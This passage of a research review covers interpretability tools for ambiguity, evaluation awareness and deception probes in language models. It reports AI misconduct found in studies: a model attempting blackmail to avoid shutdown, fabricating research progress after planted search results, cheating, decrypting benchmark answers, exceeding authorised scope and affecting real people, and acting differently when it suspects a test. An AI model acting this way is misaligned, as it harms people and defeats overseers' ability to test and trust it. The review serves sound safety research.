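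The J-lens can show only concepts that are single tokens in the model's vocabulary. It can show "France", for example, but "blackmail" appears only as the fragment "black". The researchers built an extension that handles longer words, using passages that each lead up to the chosen word, but this extension sometimes shows the eventual answer too early. Grammatical readings are even harder to show, because no single word stands for "the parse in which 'man' is a verb". The J-lens could therefore miss both parses of "The old man the boat" even if the network represents them clearly.

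The lens also treats its contents as an unordered collection, so it has the binding problem that Greff and colleagues described and can't distinguish one ambiguous animal from two ordinary ones. These gaps matter for safety because the researchers also use the lens to look for concealed intentions and for signs that the model suspects a test without saying so.

In another commentary, Patrick Butlin and three colleagues who study AI consciousness raise a broader doubt. They accept that some representations are unusually available for report and reasoning, but want more evidence that these form one connected workspace. The representations might instead reach the output through several independent mechanisms. A network could then settle on an interpretation for one purpose but leave the interpretation open for another, and a single measure of commitment would not capture the difference.

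### A replication and a possible sign of confusion

Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, worked with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia to test the J-lens on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. Twenty-five short prompts were enough to build the lens. Nanda reports that the core findings replicated, though with weaker effects. Swapping directions changed the model's reports as intended, and telling the model to think about a concept was moderately successful at bringing it into the readout. The workspace layers were less distinct than in Claude and looked like two or three overlapping bands.

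Tests on poetry and arithmetic failed. Nanda thinks this could be due to mistakes in the replication or to a weaker model. On questions that needed two facts, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate step. It is therefore unclear whether Qwen used the intermediate step or whether the directions for related words such as "France" and "Paris" overlap.

Nanda finds the evidence for some kind of internal working memory compelling. He is less convinced by the detailed claims about its structure, including the ambiguity and list results, and suspects that some may have other explanations or may not hold in other models. The replications he describes do not cover either experiment, so the evidence for a sharp choice between countries comes from Anthropic's work and the related findings it cites. He expects the J-lens to be useful mainly for suggesting hypotheses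 and to produce many false positives.

His team also found that four Chinese tokens in Qwen's vocabulary tended to appear in the J-lens when the type or context of a sentence was unclear. Each token represents a whole phrase, with meanings such as "what does it mean" and "this sentence". After a line of verse that could pass for ordinary prose, these tokens appeared at the line break, and "song" or "poem" followed in later layers. The four tokens were much less prominent when extra text made the context clear.

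Steering against these tokens made the model less likely to recognise puns, rhymes and requests for wordplay. Given "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", Qwen normally explained the two meanings of "beat", but in one example with steering it wrote only about the nutritional benefits of eggs. Puns are a useful case because a good reply has to mention both meanings.

The evidence is preliminary. The researchers chose the prompts by hand, with only two for each kind of task, and removing the tokens' directions, rather than steering against them, had little effect. The tokens also appeared on gibberish, so they may indicate that the model has failed to understand the input rather than found two meanings in it. A sentence such as "I saw the man with the telescope" would help separate these possibilities, because it is easy to understand and remains ambiguous to the end.

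## Confident answers to ambiguous images

The easiest way to look for a hidden alternative is to ask a model the same question several times. The answers would show how the model divides probability between the readings, although, as with the duck-rabbit, a change in answer would not show that the model switches between them. Answers that give the same reading in different words, such as "a duck" and "it's a duck", should count as one.

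Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues introduced, solves this by grouping answers by meaning. *Beyond Semantic Entropy* (2025) describes the grouping rule: two answers belong together if a second language model judges that each implies the other. If a share *p* of the answers falls into each group, then

H = −(sum of p ln p over all groups).

If six answers are "duck" and four are "rabbit", the entropy is 0.67 nats, close to the maximum of 0.69 for two groups. If all ten are "duck", the entropy is 0, which suggests complete certainty even though the picture is ambiguous.

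A score of 0 can occur by chance. If the logit for "duck" exceeds the logit for "rabbit" by 2, the rabbit has a probability of 12 percent, yet ten samples will all be ducks 28 percent of the time. Taking more samples solves that problem, but with a gap of 5, even a hundred samples would contain less than one rabbit on average. Models can be just as consistent when they are wrong. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets, when all the sampled answers agreed, they were wrong nearly half the time.

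### Adding noise to the picture

In *Visual Semantic Entropy*, Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) argue that vision-language models have this problem because their image representations are overconfident. They tested Qwen2.5-VL on VILP, a benchmark in which the question suggests one answer and the picture shows another, and kept the pictures the model got wrong. For each picture, they applied the logit lens to the final-layer vectors of the image tokens and averaged the entropy of the resulting word probabilities. A low average means that the probabilities are concentrated on a few words for each image token.

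Semantic entropy was high for the pictures with the least confident image tokens and low for those with the most confident ones, although the model gave wrong answers for all of them. Adding faint noise to the pictures raised the entropy by 0.16 on average. In three other combinations of model and benchmark, it rose by 0.08 to 0.09, and one of these increases was not statistically significant.

They suggest that confident image vectors produce a sharp peak in the answer probabilities, so randomly sampling words can't produce other answers. This is plausible, but the measurement can't establish the cause. No later step uses the final-layer vectors at the image positions, so their confidence can only reflect earlier processing.

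Other methods get varied answers by rewording the question. To see what this measures, Ta and colleagues paired several rewordings with several noisy copies of each picture and grouped all the answers by meaning. They calculated how much of each group came from a single rewording and how much from a single noisy copy. For Qwen2.5-VL, the average was 54 percent for rewordings and 39 percent for noisy copies, and rewording had the higher share in all four models they tested. The variety therefore comes more from the question's wording than from the picture, much as synonyms changed the preferences that Panagopoulou and colleagues measured. However, the comparison depends on the size of each change, and in a separate embedding model, rewording moved the input almost five times as far as the noise did.

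Visual Semantic Entropy keeps the question fixed. It makes ten copies of the picture with faint random noise, gets one answer for each copy, and groups the answers by meaning. The answer closest to the others in its group becomes the group's prototype. The uncertainty score is the weighted dispersion of the prototypes,

U = sum of w_j w_k d(j, k) over all ordered pairs of different groups,

where *w* is a group's share of the answers and *d* is the distance in meaning between two prototypes. With six ducks, four rabbits and a distance of 0.9, U is 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.9, or 0.43. If the other four answers were "goose", at a distance of 0.3, U would be only 0.14, while semantic entropy would be 0.67 in both cases.

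Ta and colleagues tested five models on the benchmark A-OKVQA and two to four models on each of four others. They measured the AUROC, here the probability that a wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a right one. The two models that they tested on all five benchmarks scored as follows:

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-VL: semantic entropy | Qwen2.5-VL: visual version | Gemma 3: semantic entropy | Gemma 3: visual version |
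|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-OKVQA | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| OK-VQA | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| MM-Vet | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| VILP | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| VLMs Are Biased | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.78 |

The visual version also did better in the other three models, but these scores measure how well it detects errors rather than ambiguity. The pictures in VILP and VLMs Are Biased are misleading, but each question has one right answer. "Duck" is a correct answer to the duck-rabbit, so a method that gave it a high uncertainty score would lose points in this evaluation. Ta and colleagues list one such case as a failure, in which a highly ambiguous picture got a high score although the model's answer was correct, but a detector of ambiguity should give that picture a high score.

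Some of the improvement also seems to have little to do with rival readings of an object. On A-OKVQA, the same scoring method reached 0.711 without noise and 0.783 with noise over the whole picture. With noise only outside the objects mentioned in the question and answers, it still reached 0.752, keeping more than half of the gain. The surroundings may contain useful evidence, but the noise may also expose answers that are generally unstable.

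Faint noise would reveal the rabbit only if the model were already close to choosing it. If the logit gap stays between 4 and 6 under noise, the rabbit's probability never exceeds 2 percent. A small rotation could work better on the duck-rabbit, because it can reverse LLaVA's preference. Ta and colleagues found that small geometric changes, including rotations of up to 10 degrees, worked slightly less well than noise, but they tested them on ordinary photographs.

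### Workers whose gender is hidden

If an interpretation never comes close to becoming the network's answer, researchers have to look for it inside the network. Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, did this with generated pictures of people at work, with their faces missing or hidden. They made 60 pictures for each of 15 occupations, and a human checker discarded any that revealed the person's gender.

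When asked to describe what the person was doing, three of the four open models almost never mentioned gender. The fourth, LLaVA, sometimes did, and usually said the person was male. The next question was, "If you had to guess, is this person male or female?" "Male" was the majority answer in 51 of the 60 combinations of model and occupation.

| Occupation | Women in the US workforce | "Female" answers, lowest to highest model |
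|---|---|---|
| Construction worker | 5% | 0% |
| Pilot | 7% | 12–42% |
| Florist | 66% | 12–18% |
| Nurse | 87% | 42–67% |
| Hairdresser | 92% | 3–12% |
| Babysitter | 93% | 3–28% |
| Preschool teacher | 97% | 27–60% |
| Makeup artist | 98% | 60–88% |

Only makeup artists were mostly "female" in all four models. Nurses were in three and preschool teachers in two.

To find out what the models represented internally, the researchers converted each image token's vector at each layer so they could compare it with word embeddings. They took the 20 closest words from a list of 21 female and 21 male terms and calculated the balance between female and male terms. An image's score is the average over the 5 percent of tokens that leaned most strongly either way. Unlike a standard probe, this method needs no training, but its results correlated with those of a probe trained on people of visible gender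 (r = 0.52). Shuffling the male and female labels removed 98 percent of the signal.

For florists, hairdressers and several other occupations, the score leaned female in the middle layers, then fell sharply towards the end and sometimes became male. For nurses and makeup artists, it peaked about three quarters of the way through the network, then declined but stayed female. For firefighters and construction workers, it started male and mostly became more male. Marin-Llobet and colleagues conclude that the late layers filter out female associations but not male ones.

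### Suppressed or outweighed

The female association may still be present in the late layers in a form the score can't detect. A general loss of readability would have weakened the male scores too, but those scores did not weaken. A uniform shift towards the male words would explain both patterns. A shift of 40 points would turn a florist's +35 into −5 and a firefighter's −40 into −80, without any step that acts specifically on female associations. Tracking the score through the late layers for pictures of visible women and for pictures without people would show whether such a shift exists.

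The decline in later layers may also come too late to affect the answer. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, most of the image evidence for the duck and the rabbit reached the last text token before the final few layers. A female association could similarly reach the answer from the middle layers, even if it later disappeared from the image tokens.

The study's interventions support this. The researchers removed a gender direction from the image tokens at layer 16 of Qwen2-VL, using 20 pictures per occupation. "Female" answers fell from 13 to 6 for nurses, from 12 to 8 for preschool teachers and from 9 to 6 for pilots. In another test, they added a female direction to the middle layers for three occupations that the model mostly called male. The share of "female" answers rose from about 22 percent to 100 percent, while a random direction of the same size had almost no effect. Adding the female direction in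 the late layers did not change the answers, but activations are larger there, so the addition was proportionally smaller.

The female association in the middle layers therefore does affect the answer. When the model still guesses "male", the simplest explanation is that a stronger default outweighs it. Marin-Llobet and colleagues acknowledge that they have not located the suppression. Measuring the logits for "female" and "male" separately at the last text token would help distinguish suppression from a stronger default. If the "female" logit rose and then fell, something would be suppressing it, but if it kept rising and stayed below the "male" logit, the default would be outweighing it.

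The score also may not measure an interpretation of the person at all. Changing a nurse's scrubs from blue to pink more than doubled the female score, and a pink hat roughly halved a construction worker's male score. A model may associate pink clothes or a flower shop with women without representing the person pictured as a woman. In one example, Qwen2-VL wrote that flower shops are typically associated with women, added that the job is not gender-specific, and guessed "male".

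### Comparing the two remedies

Testing how answers vary with the image and reading activations differ in cost and in what they miss:

| | Varying the image | Reading the activations |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computing | About ten more answers per question | Very little, after the initial setup |
| Access | The model's answers | The network's activations |
| Prior knowledge of the readings | Not needed | Usually needed, as word lists or labelled examples |
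| Typical miss | A reading far from winning | A reading stored in a form the tool can't detect |
| Typical false alarm | Unstable answers to a clear picture | An association that isn't a reading of the input |

Varying the image is the only option for users of closed models. Nearly all the time goes into generating the answers, since grouping and scoring them takes about a quarter of a second, and the benefit levels off at 15 to 20 answers. Reading activations is better suited to developers who know which readings matter, such as the gender of a person in a photograph. The gender study shows what each method can miss. If a model called a florist male in every noisy copy of an image, varying the image would give a score of 0. The activations would show a female association, but this wouldn't establish that the model had considered the person to be a woman.

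### Ambiguity and ignorance

How a model should respond to a high uncertainty score depends on the cause of the uncertainty, which the score alone doesn't show. *From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes uncertainty caused by an ambiguous input from uncertainty caused by missing knowledge. "When did the series The Office end?" is ambiguous because there is a British series and an American one, so the model should ask which one the user means. If a question about an obscure fact is clear but the model doesn't know the answer, a clarifying question won't help, and the model should look the fact up or express doubt.

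A model's answers can vary because the question is ambiguous or because the model hasn't learned the answer. A model that has learned only the American date might give it for both series, which would hide the ambiguity. It might also generate a different date each time for a single series, which would look like ambiguity. Nahum and colleagues therefore have a model list possible clarifications of the question instead of answering it, then group the clarifications by meaning and compute the entropy of the groups. On three benchmarks, one of them visual, this detected ambiguous inputs with an average AUROC of 0.633, against 0.609 for the best method based on answers, and used 4 to 26 times fewer output tokens. Both scores are much closer to chance (0.5) than to reliable detection.

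Standard uncertainty scores are a particularly poor guide to ambiguity. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found that these scores were lower for ambiguous questions than for questions the model got wrong, so a threshold set to catch errors would miss many ambiguous inputs. Training on ambiguity also doesn't fully carry over to predicting errors. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) trained probes to predict when a model's answers would be wrong. Probes trained on artificially induced ignorance beat a basic probe in 11 of 12 settings, while probes trained on ambiguous questions beat it in 8.

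The faceless workers differ from both the ambiguous series title and the obscure fact because the question is clear but the picture lacks the evidence to answer it. *TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) studies this problem with 1,404 matched pairs of simulated physics tests. In each pair, one version can be answered from the video, while in the other a wall hides the outcome, the video stops too early, or the question itself has no answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had the best overall score without special instructions, declined to answer 49 percent of the unanswerable versions, and 78 percent when told it could say "I don't know".

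Probes on a smaller open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, could tell answerable from unanswerable versions with an AUROC of up to 0.91, even when the researchers trained them on one kind of problem and tested them on another. The signal was also present when the model had answered an unanswerable version. Probes trained on unanswerable questions about intact videos also picked out the videos with walls (AUROC 0.84 to 0.86), which suggests that the probes weren't simply detecting the wall. These numbers are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the best layer using the test data.

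Steering showed that the model can act on this signal, but only if the prompt allows it. Adding the "unanswerable" direction to answerable videos raised refusals from 11 to 54 percent when the prompt permitted "I don't know", but only from 0 to 1 percent when the prompt did not mention that option. In a LLaVA video model, however, steering worked about equally well with both prompts.

The best response to the duck-rabbit is different again, and it is to name both animals. The drawing is complete, and a model that can recognize ducks and rabbits has all the knowledge it needs.

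### Models that ask before answering

*AmbiSteer* (Riedler, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026) is that year's clearest test of using internal signals to trigger clarification. Its ambiguous questions are like "What is the man holding?" for a photograph with several men. The right response is to ask which man in one dataset and to answer for each man in the other. If only one man fits, the model should just answer.

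The researchers trained a simple classifier to recognise ambiguous questions from Qwen3-VL-8B's activations at the end of the prompt. They then instructed three models to handle ambiguity and steered them according to the classifier's prediction. When the classifier predicted ambiguity, the steering encouraged clarification or a list of answers. Otherwise, it discouraged both.

When Riedler and colleagues always steered the models towards clarification or listing, the models responded in one of these ways to 86 percent of ambiguous questions but also to 66 percent of clear ones. When they steered only if the classifier predicted ambiguity, the rates were 74 and 17 percent, and the share of questions handled appropriately rose from 59 to 77 percent. With the instruction and no steering, that share averaged about 62 percent. They did not report results for the simpler option of giving the instruction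 only when the classifier predicts ambiguity, so it is hard to tell how much the steering adds.

The classifier was right 77 percent of the time on the clarification dataset and 94 percent on the other. A classifier that saw only the text of the question reached 59 and 84 percent, so the wording probably explains much of the high score on the second dataset. Recognising ambiguity also doesn't guarantee a good answer. A human checked each model's answers to 50 ambiguous questions. Depending on the model, 9 to 16 of those answers listed several possibilities, as they should, but described the picture wrongly.

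*CLUE* (Abrini and Chetouani, 2026) instead used attention to help a robot decide when to ask for clarification. When the instruction was "detect the apple" and the picture showed two apples, the attention from the words to the image peaked on each apple, while "the red apple" produced one peak. A small network that read these attention maps detected ambiguity with 85 percent accuracy on test scenes like those in its training data and 73 percent on new photographs. Fine-tuning the same underlying model to classify instructions as ambiguous or unambiguous gave higher accuracy, 91 and 83 percent, but the attention maps have the advantage of showing which objects the robot might confuse.

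Asking for even one clarification can help a model answer correctly. *AQuA* (2026) gave two small fine-tuned models a single clarifying hint on each of 100 highly ambiguous visual questions, after which they answered 80 and 73 percent correctly. In *Mind the Ambiguity*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) applied a similar idea to medical questions that leave out necessary details, such as whether someone can take ibuprofen for pain. Their system probes the model's activations before it answers and requests more information if the question seems too vague. They report an average accuracy gain of 9.5 percent over other approaches. They trained the probe on clear questions and vague versions written by a language model, so it may partly detect the style of the rewriting.

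These systems check whether several objects fit a description or whether details are missing. The duck-rabbit is a single object that fits two descriptions, and the LLaVA models that Takatsuki and colleagues tested counted it as one object. A detector trained on photographs of several men or two apples might therefore classify the drawing as unambiguous. Running AmbiSteer's classifier on bistable pictures and on matched drawings of plain ducks and rabbits would show whether it recognises ambiguity in general or only the presence of several candidate objects.

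## Is this a test? Two readings of the same scenario

Situations can be ambiguous, just as drawings can. A language model that manages a company's email sees only text. If the messages describe a crisis, it may be real, or researchers may have invented it to see what the model does. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's internal representation that it is being tested.

A safety test measures conduct under whichever reading, "test" or "real", governs the model's behaviour at the time. Suppose that a model takes a scenario as real in a share *q* of its runs. Its overall rate of misconduct is then

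rate = q × r_real + (1 − q) × r_test,

where r_real and r_test are the rates under each reading. If r_real is 5 percent, r_test is zero and the model takes a fifth of the test runs as real, testers will see misconduct in 1 percent of runs. If the model takes the same situation as real 95 percent of the time after release, the rate will be 4.75 percent.

### Blackmail with and without the test reading

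Gurnee and colleagues looked for such a gap in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, using a scenario designed to tempt a model into blackmail. Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as an email assistant, finds messages about an executive's affair and learns that the executive will shut it down later that day. The J-lens, which lists the words an activation makes the model more likely to say, showed "leverage" and "scandal" at the emails about the affair, then "threat", "survival" and "shutdown" at the news of the shutdown. But it also showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt.

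To test whether the second group of words affected behaviour, the researchers listed 28 words and word fragments that suggest an artificial situation, such as "fake", "scenario", "benchmark" and "simulation". Each had ranked among the lens's top 20 words somewhere in six versions of the scenario. They removed the directions for these words from the workspace layers at every position and ran each version 30 times.

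| | Unmodified model | Test-related directions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning states that the scenario is a test | 71% | 3% |
| Attempted blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

The unmodified model typically began its reasoning by identifying the scenario as a test of its ethics, then declined to act. After the ablation, it treated the shutdown as real, and in a minority of runs it concluded that blackmail was its only option. In the large majority, it still refused, reasoning that blackmail is wrong regardless of its situation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore conclude that evaluation awareness contributes to the good behaviour but isn't its only cause.

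The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. If the runs are independent, 0 of 180 is consistent with a true rate of up to about 1.7 percent, and 13 of 180 is consistent with a rate between 4 and 12 percent.

### Search results that might be planted

The same paper describes a case in which the model could read search results as genuine or as a prompt injection, which is text that someone plants in a web page or document to manipulate the model that reads it. An automated auditor told Claude Opus 4.5 to search for anything it was curious about, and the model chose recent interpretability research. The auditor returned invented results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team and deployed unsafe models. In its reply, the model ignored these results and described progress in interpretability that it had made up.

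At a position inside the invented results, the lens mostly showed words such as "fake", "injection", "fraud" and "poison". When the user asked whether the model had seen the results, the lens showed "honest", "truth" and "disclosure".

Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model left out the results because it had recognised an injection. The readout fits this, but they report no ablation here, so the causal claim is less well supported than in the blackmail experiment. Recognising an injection also doesn't explain why the model made up progress, since it could have said that the results looked false. The word "fake" is ambiguous too, since it fits both an outsider's injection and a test by the auditor, which is what the results actually were.

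### Whether the readings compete

"Fake" and "threat" both appeared while the model read the blackmail emails, but this doesn't establish that two rival readings coexisted. The words came from different positions, one early in the prompt and the other at the shutdown announcement. They are also compatible, since someone reading a thriller can follow the threat while knowing that the story is fiction. A model that had settled firmly on "test" could likewise still represent "threat" and "survival". The reading that would conflict with "fake" is "genuine", and Gurnee and colleagues don't report how strongly the model represented that.

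The ablation shows that the test reading affects behaviour, but not that it suppresses the other reading. The sense of threat may have been equally strong with and without the ablation, while the test reading separately made the model less likely to choose blackmail.

To detect suppression, researchers would have to track the strengths of "test" and "real" separately, token by token. They could write a series of versions of the scenario, from clumsy to entirely plausible, for instance by placing the affair and the shutdown further apart in time. A smooth shift from "test" to "real" along the series would suggest graded belief, while a jump would suggest commitment to one reading. They could also repeat the ablation while measuring the "real" reading. If the "test" reading had been suppressing it, the "real" reading should strengthen more than it does after an equally large change in unrelated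 directions.

Measuring both readings requires a score for each, and one already exists. In an appendix, Gurnee and colleagues define a score for evaluation awareness as the average log-probability that the lens assigns to "fictional" and "simulation" minus the average for a hundred unrelated words. Because the score is a difference between log-probabilities, it can't fall merely because some third word became more probable. A matching score for words such as "genuine" would measure the other reading, that the scenario is real.

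A single scale from "test" to "real" may be too simple, because a scenario can be both. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes an exercise in which the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the intended scope that affected real people and organisations. A model could have correctly read this exercise as a test and still wrongly inferred that its actions had no real consequences. Researchers would need separate probes for "someone is evaluating this" and "these actions affect real people".

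### Probes that may detect only the format

Most other studies of evaluation awareness use linear probes on open models. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) set each probe's direction to the difference between average activations in testing and deployment contexts. It then compared the probes with random ones and with classifiers that used only cues such as prompt length.

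*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) built a probe from a direction in model activations, derived from 16 pairs of prompts that differed in whether the model was talking to a real user or an AI evaluator. In each of six models, the probe at its best layer distinguished honesty-benchmark questions from real users' messages with an AUROC above 0.7. But its scores barely predicted whether a model's reply would show evaluation awareness, as rated by a judge model. The judge found no sign of it in at least 93.9 percent of each model's replies. The rank correlation between the probe's scores and the judge's never exceeded 0.19, and for four of the six models a random direction did at least as well.

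The low correlation is weaker evidence of a mismatch than it looks, because stated awareness was so rare. If a share *p* of replies gets a positive score, even a probe that ranks all of those replies highest has a correlation of at most about √(3p(1 − p)). This limit is 0.38 when the share is 5 percent, and 0.07 for Nemotron3-49B, where the share was 0.17 percent.

The probes may also be responding to a prompt's format rather than to the network's reading "this is a test". *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) rewrote ordinary requests in benchmark formats such as multiple choice, and a standard probe classified 94.5 percent of them as evaluations. Training on pairs that separated format from context reduced this to 7.2 percent. Format can be real evidence of a test, but a standard probe can't show whether the network inferred that it was being tested or only registered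 the layout. Heidari and colleagues' comparison of benchmark questions with users' messages has the same weakness.

### Turning activations into sentences

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, took a different approach that needs no examples of tests. A natural language autoencoder has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives one activation in place of a word's embedding and writes a short description of it. The reconstructor reads only that description and tries to reproduce the activation. Training rewards descriptions from which the reconstructor can recover the original *h*, and the researchers measure success as

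1 − (mean of |h − ĥ|²) / (mean of |h − h̄|²),

where ĥ is the reconstruction and h̄ the average activation. Their autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true, and they often contain false details. One description of a passage on Korean historical records named a source that the passage never mentions. Broad themes were more reliable than specifics, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more likely to be true.

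*What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* measures evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 by sampling 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript. A transcript counts as aware if a grader finds a clear reference to testing in the description for any of the 50 tokens. More than 5 percent of transcripts counted as aware in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in writing. The rate was 26 percent on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and under 1 percent on real conversations. Because one description is enough, a rate of 26 percent could mean that only about one token in 200 had a description that referred to testing.

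Gurnee and colleagues later applied their J-lens score to the same evaluations and found similar patterns:

| Change | Natural language autoencoder | J-lens score |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations instead of real use | Over 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, against 4% of coding sessions | Higher than coding sessions in 12 of 16 |
| Steering towards or away from "test" | Moved as expected in all six evaluations | Moved as expected in all six |
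| Rewriting prompts to look like real use | Equal or lower in all eleven evaluations | Lower in all eleven, significantly in eight |

The steering result is the least informative of these. The researchers built the steering direction from prompts stating that the model is being tested, so any tool that can detect such a statement should also detect the added direction. Rewriting the prompts is a better check because it doesn't change the network, although it often removes the benchmark format too.

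Neither tool gives the probability the model assigns to being in a test. On the blackmail evaluation, the autoencoder detected test awareness less often than the model stated it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues attribute this to sampling only 50 tokens from very long responses, but even tokens next to an explicit statement of awareness produced descriptions that didn't mention a test. They recommend using the measure only to compare conditions.

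One example comes close to showing two options at once. A user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The verbalizer's descriptions referred to the reward, a possible alignment test, and both odd and even answers, without favoring either. Because the verbalizer can invent details, the example suggests but does not prove that the two options coexisted.

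### Damage, doses and controls

The odd-number study also included a control that the blackmail experiment lacks. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference at a single token. Odd answers were more common than after adding a random vector, and every answer was still a number, so the edit had a specific effect without breaking the model.

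Removing 28 directions at every position is a larger intervention, and it might raise blackmail by damaging the model or by creating a state that never occurs naturally. The coherent ethical refusals are evidence against severe damage, but mild damage could explain a rise of 7 percentage points. Changes with no obvious link to safety can have such effects. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) examines how steering towards traits such as openness can interfere with a model's resistance to harmful requests. Control runs therefore need to be scored for blackmail attempts as well as fluency.

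Ablating random directions would be too weak a control. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, 28 random directions contain on average only 0.7 percent of an activation's squared length, so removing them changes almost nothing. A fair control would change the activation as much as the real ablation does. Gurnee and colleagues used such a control when they studied how Claude describes its own experience, but they report none for blackmail. *SteerCheck* (2026) discusses a stricter comparison for steering, using a direction constructed like the real one but with randomised signs.

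Even a well-matched control might not show what the removed directions represent. In other transcripts, "fake" appeared in the planted search results and when Opus 4.6 was inserting a fabricated bug into code. Removing the "fake" direction may therefore weaken the model's ability to recognise deception in general. Repeating the ablation with only words like "benchmark" and "simulation" would help separate evaluation awareness from general suspicion.

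It would also help to vary how much of the test signal is removed. If removing a quarter, a half and then all of it raised blackmail steadily while the text remained coherent, damage would be a less likely explanation. An effect that appeared only with full removal would be more suspect. In the three alignment evaluations where Opus 4.6 had shown much stated or unstated awareness of being tested, gradually stronger steering away from "test" steadily reduced both, but those results measure awareness rather than misconduct. The range of strengths matters too. Heidari and colleagues found that steering towards "evaluation" made models mention testing more often, but at some large strengths Qwen3-32B returned empty replies.

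In about 52 of the unmodified blackmail runs, the model never called the scenario a test, yet it attempted blackmail in none of them. If the model attempts blackmail 7 percent of the time when it takes the scenario as real, the chance of no blackmail in 52 such runs is only about 2 percent. So either the model read the scenario as a test in most of these runs without saying so, or the ablation did more than remove that reading. The first explanation is plausible because the activations over the emails are identical in all 30 runs of a version, and the runs diverge only after the model starts writing.

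### Recognising tests in newer models

Anthropic now checks models for unstated awareness of being tested before releasing them. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports the results by conversation turn. Only internal measurements indicated awareness in 6.5 percent of turns, only the model's written text did in 0.8 percent, and both did in 0.3 percent. Another 9.4 percent were unclear. The two signs occurred together about four times as often as they would by chance, but the internal method clearly detected awareness in only about a quarter of the turns where the model stated it.

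Written reasoning may become less useful as a check. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model is among the best the company has tested at controlling what its reasoning contains. Anthropic takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

Awareness of a test appeared to shape a choice in 43 percent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the system card contains little information about how this awareness changed behaviour. The direction of that change matters because recognising a test doesn't always improve conduct. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6 worked out which web-search benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers.

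Researchers can measure how reading a scenario as a test affects a model's behaviour by changing the prompt, without modifying the network. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent, while its predecessor's barely changed, from 57 to 53 percent. The result is tentative because it comes from one environment. The model might also have cheated less because it knew from the added line that someone was measuring its behaviour, which could discourage cheating even in real work. Researchers could test that explanation with a line saying that a customer will review every action.

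The same comparison would be useful for OpenAI's evaluation of whether a model facing a hard or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 percent of cases without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of failures doesn't establish reliability and that readers should consider it alongside the findings on evaluation awareness. If r_test is zero, Astra's rate of zero could mean that it stays within its limits even when it takes the task as real, or that it almost never took this task as real.

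## Deception probes and the difference between a rejected reading and a lie

A model that interprets a scenario as a test without reporting it gives an incomplete answer, but not necessarily a dishonest one. A monitor that flags any active but unreported alternative would still flag that answer, as in the duck-rabbit example at the start. To avoid such false alarms, the monitor must clearly distinguish a rejected reading from a lie.

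### What makes an answer a lie

Suppose a model answers "duck" in four situations:

| Situation | Represents as true | Says | Aims to make the listener believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected reading (duck-rabbit drawing) | Duck | Duck | Duck |
| Lie (plain rabbit) | Rabbit | Duck | Duck |
| Announced game of wrong answers (plain rabbit) | Rabbit | Duck | Nothing false |
| Honest mistake (plain rabbit) | Duck | Duck | Duck |

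The network may represent both animals in any of these situations, so finding "rabbit" in the activations isn't enough to identify a lie. A probe has to detect which animal the model treats as the correct reading, or detect the attempt to mislead.

Researchers differ on whether the definition of deception should include the system's aim. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, focus on strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief to achieve something. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, look only for "knowing falsehoods", statements the model believes to be false. They count a model as believing something if the context clearly states it, if the model says it once any pressure to say otherwise is gone, or if the model could not have done well in training without learning it.

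The pressure criterion can mislabel honest answers about ambiguous inputs as lies. LLaVA usually calls the duck-rabbit a duck, but the hint "It's Easter" makes "rabbit" more probable. If we treated the hint as pressure, "rabbit" would count as a knowing falsehood, even though it is a correct description and the hint may only have changed which reading the model favored.

### How a linear probe detects deception

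To train a linear deception probe, researchers collect honest and deceptive responses and record the activation *h* at one layer for each token. Logistic regression then finds weights *w* and a constant *b* that make

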